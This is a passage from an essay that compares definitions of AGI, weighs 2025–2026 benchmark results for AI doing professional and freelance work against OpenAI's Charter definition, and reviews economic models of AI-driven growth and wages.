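Surveys of AI researchers have used definitions much closer to OpenAI's. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labour" when they can do the same for every occupation. For both milestones, respondents had to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore work, such as jury service, for which being human is itself a qualification.

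The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The dates are the years in which the average reached 50%, not the middle respondent's answers, although people often call them medians.

A gap of almost seventy years is very odd. If machines could do every task in a bookkeeper's job better and more cheaply, it's hard to see what would prevent them from doing the job. Grace and colleagues also found the gap surprising and say they don't know the cause. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that researchers surveyed in 2016 also put full automation decades later than high-level machine intelligence, at 122 years away.

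The wording of the two questions may explain much of the difference between the answers. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties they overlooked when asked about "every task". Some may also have included physical work only when they thought about occupations, or have answered about adoption rather than feasibility, despite the instructions.

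The physical-work explanation looks a little weaker given the jobs that respondents thought likely to be among the last automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, followed by science, while building and repair work was not in the top five. The surveys also show that wording alone can change a forecast substantially. Respondents' forecasts put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away when the researchers fixed the probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away when they fixed the years and asked for probabilities.

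The dates are now mainly of historical interest. The same respondents thought AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took three. Faisal mentions two examples from 2026, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence had already moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

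*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that defined "human-level machine intelligence" as machines that, taken together, do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The tasks are those in O*NET, a US database of occupations. This definition specifies the share of tasks, the comparison group, the task list and the base year, which the Charter leaves open. It leaves out what the machines may cost, and counting database entries gives a rare task as much weight as a common one unless the tester corrects for that.

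### Defining AI by what it does to the world

"Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society rather than by comparison with people. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A machine's test scores are therefore only a clue to whether it qualifies.

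The steam engine shows how much this differs from the Charter definition. It could not do most people's jobs, yet it helped to transform how they lived and worked. AI could likewise be transformative, for instance by speeding up science, while people still did most paid work. Machines could also be able to do most jobs without being transformative, if law, cost or distrust kept them out of workplaces. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that generality alone isn't thought to be enough to change a society. The technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to further inventions that use it.

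An effect of that size is hard to miss but comes too late to be useful as a warning. Ben Mann's version defines the term by ability again, counting AI as transformative once agents can pass for human workers in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. AI could pass this test before the transformation, but that would be a warning only if AI's ability to do the jobs leads to a transformation.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a narrower economic test for what he calls "artificial capable intelligence", in which an AI has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the emphasis on a long and complicated real task but worry that rewarding profit alone could encourage developers to build systems with harmful goals. The result also depends heavily on luck and market conditions, and a single successful trade would be weak evidence that the system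 could do anyone's job.

### One claim, several verdicts

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones compared these approaches by applying them to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim summarized an argument common between 2023 and 2025 and was not any one person's exact statement. The evidence also came from those years.

The claim could hold if AGI means beating people at a set of thinking tasks and everyone accepts that the set is broad enough. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but the claim failed under their definition because GPT-5 would have had to match the adult at everything. *Levels of AGI* rated the systems it assessed as Emerging. Chollet's approach didn't support the claim either. The economic definition left the claim undecided, because there was no evidence that AI could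 replace workers across the economy. Aguilera Briones also included a position from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues that gives no yes or no answer, because they doubt that the field needs one shared definition.

Part of this comparison is already out of date. The verdict under Chollet's definition relied on the best score in the 2025 competition for ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that score as 24%, but the winning entry in 2026 scored 91.25%. ARC Prize still doesn't call any system AGI, so the verdict may be the same, but the reason is now the limits of what the test covers rather than failure on the test. Aguilera Briones also chose the definitions and scored them alone, so another researcher might rate some differently.

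The main result doesn't depend much on those ratings. Better evidence about AI can't settle a disagreement over whether AGI requires broad mental abilities or only good work. A supporter of the claim could reply that a machine able to do most of what an educated adult is paid for shouldn't fail because its memory works differently. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is an argument for choosing a different definition. Without a list of tasks fixed in advance, people who want to avoid choosing can always pick tasks that the latest system happens to do well, which is the main weakness of judging AI by "many tasks".

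### What the economic definition gains and loses

The economic definition is more closely tied than other definitions to what most people want to know about AGI, such as whether it will make their country richer or whether they will lose their job to it. A score for reasoning or memory doesn't show either. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition does not directly predict automation or how AI will spread through the economy. Burnell and colleagues likewise recommend tests of real work for predicting economic effects, and tests of mental abilities for explaining why a system fails. For example, a developer trying to fix a model might learn more from its score of zero on a memory test than from seeing that it kept a ledger badly.

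The drawback of the economic definition is that it mixes ability with market conditions. Aguilera Briones writes that economic value isn't a property of a mind. A self-service checkout does much of a cashier's work without having a cashier's abilities, because the shop has customers scan their own groceries. A machine could also understand medieval poetry very well, yet almost nobody would pay for it. A fall in prices can also change whether the same machines meet the definition, as it did in the example economy of 100 workers.

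Morris and colleagues also object that a definition based on economic value seems to require people to deploy a system before it can count as AGI, so laws or public opposition could prevent it from qualifying. The objection applies to any measure based on jobs actually replaced. It applies less to OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans, because a tester can check that by giving both the same work.

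## Do today's AI systems meet the economic definition?

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Asked whether Astra itself might mark the arrival, he answered, "I think it might be about this model", and Fried reports that he ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era."

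This was not a formal declaration by OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether it was, Brockman said that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack that Siegler quotes. Some coverage blurred the difference between Brockman's belief and a company declaration. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI itself says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, and gave the Charter definition in the same sentence. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had checked Astra against its own Charter and announced that it passed, but OpenAI had not done so. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, more accurately reports that OpenAI isn't officially calling Astra AGI and that the belief is Brockman's own.

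Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Brockman and wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, so he isn't a neutral judge. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, but that wouldn't settle whether Astra meets the Charter definition, which is about paid work.

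Astra's launch offered limited evidence about paid work. Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn unfamiliar games. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of professional work. Results on other tests of paid work range from better than professionals to far worse.

### GDPval: single tasks against a professional

GDPval compares AI with professionals one task at a time. It has 1,320 tasks, thirty for each of its 44 mainly digital occupations. The people who designed the tasks had at least four years' experience in their field and fourteen on average, according to Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a possible client from a spreadsheet of prices. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation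 firm has to turn two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, according to Brand and Burnham's (2026) review for the research group Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

An expert then compares the AI's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and either picks the better one or calls a tie. When OpenAI published the benchmark in 2025, the best model won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

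Because ties count towards the win-or-tie rate, parity with professionals is above 50%. If an AI's work is just as good as the professionals' and graders call a tie 14% of the time, the other 86% of comparisons should split evenly, which gives a win-or-tie rate of 14% + 43% = 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was well above that, and it won more than twice as often as it lost. So about seven months before Astra came out, a model was already producing better finished work than experienced professionals on this set of tasks.

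That is a strong result, but the rate doesn't record how bad the losses were. A quote with clumsy formatting and a quote with a zero missing from the price each count as one loss, although only the second could cost the firm its profit on the sale. About 5% of the tasks have also become easier with time because they are written from a point in time that has now passed. One example is a request for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can now look up what happened.

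Later scores often come from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and are easy to misread. GDPval-AA uses only the 220 public tasks. In the version that Brand and Burnham describe, the AI model Gemini 3 Pro compares the work of two models, with no human work included, and picks the better one. The results are used to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

In the usual version of the Elo system, a player rated 190 points above another should win about three games in four. This also holds for two models, and the gap would be the same whether both were much worse than a professional or both were much better. A model can therefore rank first on GDPval-AA without anyone learning how its work compares with a professional's. Artificial Analysis could fix this by adding the professionals' work to the comparisons, though an AI would still do the judging.

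### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on whole projects instead of single tasks. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients through the website Upwork. The projects span 23 fields and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. One client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another wanted the song "Singin' in the Rain" arranged for specified instruments.

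The AI gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects where they find the AI's work at least as good.

When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported automation rates of 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, but that figure covered only 218 of the projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, as the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

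The newest scores are much higher. Hinchcliffe (2026) reports in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that, in a comparison Anthropic published in November, Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. The leading score had therefore doubled about four times in a little over a year. That pace can't continue, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The model that prompted "Welcome to the AGI era" still fell short of the freelancer on about four projects in five.

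Some of the rise before July came from a better set-up. The original tests had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software. By July, each agent had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than thirty professional programs, and a powerful graphics chip for projects that needed one. A second AI agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety added this critic because agents tend to overrate their own work. These changes seem fair, since a company using AI for such projects would do the same.

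The July budgets also allow a rough estimate of the cost per acceptable project. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. A hundred attempts at the full $150 would cost $15,000 and produce about sixteen acceptable projects, or roughly $950 each, compared with the average of $600 that the original clients had paid. At Fable 5.2's success rate and the same budget, the cost would fall to about $360. The true figures are probably lower because many projects don't use up the budget, but these estimates leave out the wages of whoever has to check the deliveries to find the acceptable ones.

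That checking is hard to hand over to another AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its combined score for older models was about the same as people's, 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models. GPT-5.5's automation rate was 6.25% according to people and 17.9% according to the judge. For Opus 4.8, the rates were 8.33% and 18.8%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its scores for these two were two to three times as high as people's.

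One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests why. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to be based on was bare and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and agents were still bad at using such programs. An AI judge therefore tends to miss the faults that an AI worker is most likely to leave. This is a reason to be careful with any test graded by a model, including GDPval-AA.

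### Do longer jobs defeat the machines?

METR's time horizons suggest that today's AI systems meet the economic definition. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a 50% chance of success, up from about an hour in early 2025. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the AI is more likely to fail at software tasks that take a person longer.

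The Center for AI Safety looked for the same pattern in freelance work and didn't find it. When it grouped projects by how long they had taken the freelancer, the models' success rate was flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art or coding work that would take a person hours, but they fail at other jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music by ear or trying out a video game to see whether it plays well.

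METR's 27-hour figure therefore does not apply to every job that takes up to 27 hours. Half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index took the freelancer 11.5 hours or less, so if METR's figure carried over, the best models should complete most of them. Even Fable 5.2 completed only 41.3%. METR's result is good evidence about programming and similar work, where a computer can often check the answer, but much weaker evidence about work such as making a wedding video.

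### Bankers, lawyers and a wider exam

Two further tests are closer to ordinary office work than the freelance projects. *APEX-Agents*, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks devised by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. One task is to determine whether the data exposed in a security breach counts as personal data under European law. Each task takes an expert about two hours. The AI has to find what it needs in a deliberately messy set of folders, with duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients.

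When *APEX-Agents* (2026) came out in January, the best model completed 24.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%. These scores belong to models several generations older than Astra, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do at the end of the year. They also don't compare the AI with a person. Another model checks each answer against a list of facts it should contain, and a busy junior lawyer might also miss some of those facts.

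Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of work, with 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. A Berkeley team led by the computer scientist Dawn Song released it in June 2026, and more than 250 experts from those fields helped build it, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. The best combination of model and agent at the time, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex, passed 26.2% of the tasks. In the hardest group, the average across all systems was 2.6%. Results varied by field, from above 60% in computational mathematics and agriculture to below 30% in visual media and education.

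Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5. The two sets of scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI ran its own models in its own research environment and reported the highest score at any level of effort. Some of the jump from 26.2% may come from this difference in set-up. If OpenAI's figure is about right, Astra can pass more than half of a broad set of professional tasks. Of everything in the launch materials, this result comes closest to supporting Brockman's view, but passing a task is not the same as doing it better than a professional.

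### Why the scores are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared three of these tests in February 2026, when the best scores were 74%, 30% and 4%.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tasks come from | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
| Usual result | Documents and spreadsheets | A short written answer | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
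| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Far more than the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Who grades | Human experts | An AI with a list of facts | Human judges |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Opus 4.6 held both of the lower records, so the difference between 30% and 4% can't come from one test using a better AI. Much of it probably comes from the kind of file the worker has to produce. Language models are much better with text than with pictures and sound, and the Remote Labor Index is full of pictures and sound because it was designed around projects whose results a judge could look at or listen to. Much remote work, such as payroll or customer support, doesn't involve producing either, so the automation rate may understate what AI can do across remote jobs as a whole.

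The choice of tasks lowers the scores on APEX-Agents too. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how far this moved the tasks from ordinary work. A test with only difficult tasks is useful for ranking models, but lawyers also do many easy tasks in a normal week.

Brand and Burnham suspect that the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents also understated the models' abilities because of the tools they provided. The Remote Labor Index uses a Linux desktop that can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so the AI has to use free alternatives. On APEX-Agents, it has to manage 79 separate tools, many of which only repackage software it could have used directly. But the tools don't fully explain the low scores. The Remote Labor Index had already added more software and allowed much more time when it tested Opus 4.5, and the model still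 scored only 4%.

All three tests also make the work easier than it is in real life. In each one, the AI gets a complete written brief and is graded on what it produces. The requirements never change partway through, and the AI never has to find out what the client really wants. This is fairly realistic for a freelancer with a clear commission, but it leaves out much of an employee's job. For example, a bookkeeper who gets a box of receipts and a note saying "same as last year?" has to work out what the task is before starting on it.

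Brand and Burnham therefore argue that even top marks wouldn't show that AI could take over whole digital professions. They would expect people to do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. They seem right to me about what the tests measure, but their forecast is less certain because models could also get better at planning and checking.

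Epoch AI has since tested models in conditions closer to a real workplace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged the results by the standard it expects of employees. None of the six met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. One small research group can't represent the whole economy, and its standards may be unusually high. But the people who judged the work were the ones who needed it done, which is an advantage over the larger tests.

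Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". The second label fits the scores well because they are uneven.

### Physical work

None of these tests asks a machine to lift, cook or repair anything, although such work counts on a plain reading of the Charter.

Robotaxis are the clearest case of machines doing physical work for paying customers. In several American cities, Waymo's cars carry passengers on ordinary streets with nobody at the wheel. This is a fairly strong form of autonomy, because passengers don't supervise the driving and usually couldn't take over. But the success is narrow, because robotaxis work in areas their operators have chosen, and people still clean and repair the cars and handle situations the software can't. The system that drives the car also can't load a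 van or carry a parcel up the stairs, which many people who drive for a living have to do.

Recent evidence on general-purpose robots comes mostly from simulation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. In one of them, RoboDojo Sim, a model controls a simulated robot with two arms. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and GPT-6 Astra 29.8%, in tests that Anthropic ran itself.

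It is surprising that a general language model can do this at all, and the result suggests that some of what these models learn from text and images carries over to controlling a body. But mistakes in a simulation do no damage, and a simulated score doesn't show whether a robot could cope with a real kitchen's wet floors, worn-out hinges and people walking through. Nor does it show whether the robot's hands would survive years of use at a price below a cook's wages. Hinchcliffe expects AI to cause very large disruption to work, but warns that skill in simulation is not the same as having a fleet of working humanoid robots.

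### A verdict for each reading

Today's AI systems don't meet the definition if it covers the whole economy, which is the reading closest to OpenAI's wording. In the United States, the jobs that people can do entirely from home account for less than half of all wages, so even a system that could do all of them would not meet it. Today's systems are far from doing all of those jobs, and apart from driving there is little sign of them replacing people in physical jobs.

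Today's systems don't meet METR's reading of the definition either, which excludes physical work but includes projects that last for months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, roughly six times the longest time horizon METR reported, and the model fails half the tasks of that horizon's length. Results from freelance projects and from Epoch's own office also suggest that today's systems fall short.

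The third reading requires AI to be able to automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote in 2023. Of the three readings for desk work, this one has the strongest evidence against it, because the threshold leaves so little room for failure. The Remote Labor Index probably includes too much animation and 3D design to represent remote jobs fairly. But correcting for that would have to raise the 41.3% figure to nearly 100% to meet the threshold, and a job is usually harder to automate than a project with a complete brief.

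AI does seem to meet a weaker reading of the definition, which requires only that it produce better work than professionals on most self-contained digital tasks. GDPval suggests that it has done so since early 2026. This reading drops the words "highly autonomous", since a person still has to write the brief and check the result. It also replaces "most economically valuable work" with a sample of the tasks that are easiest to send to a computer.

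Brockman's belief is easiest to defend on that weaker reading, but he earlier described AGI as AI that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra's score of 20.8% on the Remote Labor Index makes it hard to argue that it meets that description, if designing a ring or arranging a song counts as an intellectual task.

The conclusions about desk work could change quickly. The best automation rate in the index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% between July and November 2026, and a similar rise in 2027 would take it above half of the projects. The conclusion about the whole economy will probably last longer, because it also depends on robots that can do hands-on jobs outside a simulation.

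## Would such systems speed up growth, and what would happen to wages?

Any prediction of what would happen if AI met the Charter definition rests on models of an economy that nobody has seen. Most of these models assume machines that can do all work, while the Charter requires only that they can do most of it. Much of the disagreement among economists comes from that difference.

The boldest prediction is explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses the term for a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 30%. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

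### When firms can build workers

Today, adding machines brings smaller and smaller gains because the number of people to use them stays about the same. A second computer helps a bookkeeper a little, and a third is nearly useless. If machines could do the bookkeeper's job and every other job, a firm that bought twice as many machines would have twice the workers as well as twice the equipment, so it would produce about twice as much.

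Economists write this as Y = AK. Y is a year's output, K is the stock of capital (which now includes the machine workers), and A is the output per dollar of capital. Each year, people save a share s of output and invest it in new capital, while a share d of capital wears out. Capital therefore grows by sY − dK a year. Dividing by K gives a growth rate of sA − d, and output grows at the same rate.

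Suppose people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital yields a third of a dollar of output a year, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3.3%. Growth is 20% if that dollar yields $1 and 30% if it yields $1.40. This growth can continue without new inventions, but it isn't necessarily fast. Its speed depends on how cheaply a machine can replace a worker and on how much people save.

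In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth exceeds 30% a year if a machine worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7) to build, where s is the share of output that people save. If they save 20%, the threshold is about $15,000. Their best guess at how much computation a human brain does, priced on 2023 hardware, also gave a cost of about $15,000. If the brain does ten times as much computation, which is within the range of estimates, the cost is $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate it would fall tenfold in about eight years. The estimate leaves out robot bodies, and a single industrial robot for spot welding cost around $100,000.

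Growth depends just as much on saving. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) simulates an economy that reaches AGI, defined as AI able to perform every task that humans can. Output ends up growing by 18% a year. A dollar of capital yields 50 cents a year and a tenth of capital wears out annually, so 18% growth requires people to save 56% of everything the economy produces. If they saved 25%, the same economy would grow by 2.5%, an ordinary rate. The simulated households save so much because capital earns such a high return. Erdil and Besiroglu think actual saving could rise, because more income would go to people who save a lot of it, or fall, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now.

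### Machines that do research

So far A has stayed fixed. Research raises it by finding better designs and methods, and a good idea can be used in every factory at once. If machines can do the research, higher output pays for more machine researchers, which raise A and therefore output again.

Population growth used to create a similar loop. More food supported more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food, and growth sped up over the centuries. The loop broke in about 1900, when richer families were having fewer children. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the researcher Tom Davidson argued in a 2021 report that AI could restart it. Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

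The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from US data that implies doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25%. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines also doubled production, because the two gains together would multiply output by 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Output would then have grown more than the inputs, so the next doubling would come sooner. If shortages of land or minerals meant that doubling the machines raised production by only 60%, output would grow by a factor of 1.6 × 1.25 = 2, which is about the break-even point.

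On paper, growth that keeps speeding up in this way makes output infinite on a particular date, which economists call a singularity. Real output can't be infinite, so the model must stop being true before then. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that such an explosion is possible if AI fully automates both production and research.

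More recent work suggests that much less automation might be enough for explosive growth. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) ran a simple simulation in which machines take over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and it produced a singularity within six years. This is probably the most plausible route to an early explosion, because software is the field where today's systems do best. But automating all software research is a long way beyond METR's results for today's systems.

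Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from a similar assumption but reaches a less extreme conclusion. The paper defines AGI as the ability to do any economically valuable work, including science, given enough computing power. Output then grows faster than computing power, but at a steady rate, so there is no singularity. If computing power grew by 30% a year, output would grow by about 40% a year, based on the US estimate of how hard ideas are to find. That would still be explosive growth by Erdil and Besiroglu's standard.

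This is because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In the models with a singularity, a richer economy spends its extra income on more machines, so the number of machines grows faster as output rises. Whether automated research leads to fast growth or to ever-faster growth therefore depends partly on how quickly the economy can turn money into chips, power stations and the factories that make them.

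Research may also still need people. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. If that decision stays slow, research won't speed up as much as the calculation does.

### Slow tasks hold back fast ones

Jones's example is about a bottleneck task, one that output depends on and that stays slow or expensive when machines take over the other tasks. A restaurant with unlimited free bookkeeping, menu design and advertising can't serve many more dinners without more cooks. Something similar may have happened with computers. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but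 the person sitting at it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. Suppose an economy needs desk work (D) and hands-on work (H), both equally important. It starts with one unit of each, and machines then expand the desk work while the hands-on work stays at one unit. Output is 2 ÷ (1/D + 1/H) if the elasticity is 0.5, and the square root of D × H if it is 1.

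| Desk work | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, even unlimited desk work only doubles output, and the first tenfold increase in desk work brings most of that gain. With an elasticity of 1, output has no upper limit. Economists call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity is below 1, because the scarcest task then limits total output.

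Jones and Tonetti applied this reasoning to the United States, supposing that machines become infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to account for a third of national income. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5 it rises by half, and with 0.75 it more than triples. These gains happen only once, so a rise of a fifth spread over ten years would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

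The calculation assumes that nobody changes jobs. If all the desk workers in the example economy retrained for hands-on work, there would be two units of it, and output would be four times its starting level instead of twice. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers and other inputs move like this, and find that if machines did 90% of tasks almost without limit, output would rise a hundredfold at an elasticity of 0.5. That would mean growth of 58% a year if the rise took ten years, or about 10% a year if it took fifty. The truth probably lies between the two calculations, since some accountants could become electricians, but not all of them, and not quickly. A hundredfold rise would also require far more machines than exist. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have simulated at most 100 million workers.

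Nobody knows the right elasticity. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on studies of how easily capital substitutes for labour in the US economy, with estimates between 0.45 and 0.87. Jones and Tonetti point out that substitution between capital and labour differs from substitution between tasks, because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. Both kinds of estimate come from economies where the balance between tasks changes slowly, so they may be a poor guide to an economy in which a large part of all work suddenly costs almost nothing.

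### What happens when "most" becomes "all"?

Jones and Tonetti accept that a bottleneck limits output only while it lasts, and their long-run results depend heavily on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes. If 5% of tasks always need people, automating the rest still makes the economy much richer, but growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at that 5%. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at about 0.5% a year.

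The Charter definition covers only "most" economically valuable work, so meeting it would leave the bottlenecks in place, though they might not last. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that firms would have strong reasons to remove them, because the last human tasks become extremely valuable once everything else is cheap. If machines took over an equal number of tasks each year, most of the growth would come as the last tasks were automated.

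Jones and Tonetti use US history to estimate how fast this might happen. They argue that a firm gains little when it first replaces a worker with a machine, because it switches when the two cost about the same. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people mostly don't. They calculate that the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if the set of automated tasks had not changed after 1950.

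Jones and Tonetti then simulated two versions of this process. In the slower one, machines keep improving as they have across private business, and growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the faster one, the whole economy behaves like the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. They regard these versions as extremes and expect something in between.

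The historical figures are less certain than they look. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to determine which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". With their main settings, they estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation was half as fast as the tool's results indicate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

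Critics also think the past is the wrong guide. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each group takes weak links. Today's systems offer some support for both sides, since they are improving rapidly at desk work but very little at physical jobs.

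*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that even if AI does 99% of the work, the 1% that consists of human oversight would prevent a singularity. Even if that is right, output could still grow a great deal. By Jones and Tonetti's formula for one-off gains, removing every limit except a task that makes up 1% of costs would raise output a hundredfold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and about sevenfold if it is 0.3.

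Limits on land and energy would also eventually stop explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land, and that the Earth receives roughly a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use. Even if output needed land in proportion, it could grow more than fiftyfold before land ran out. That would take about 16 years at 30% a year, so these limits would not prevent explosive growth from starting. Slow adoption could prevent it, because the same gains spread over many decades would never reach 30% a year.

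Growth statistics might give little warning of whether full automation was coming. In Jones and Tonetti's slower version, an economy heading for full automation and one that will always need some human work look the same for about 75 years. Eventually, the share of income that goes to owners of capital rises towards 100% in the fully automating economy and falls towards zero in the other. In the United States, that share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Full automation would also raise it, but a rise over two decades could have many other causes.

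### When wages rise and when they collapse

In their review of the research, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth and cut the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. Wages could rise or fall, since workers would get a much smaller share of a much larger total.

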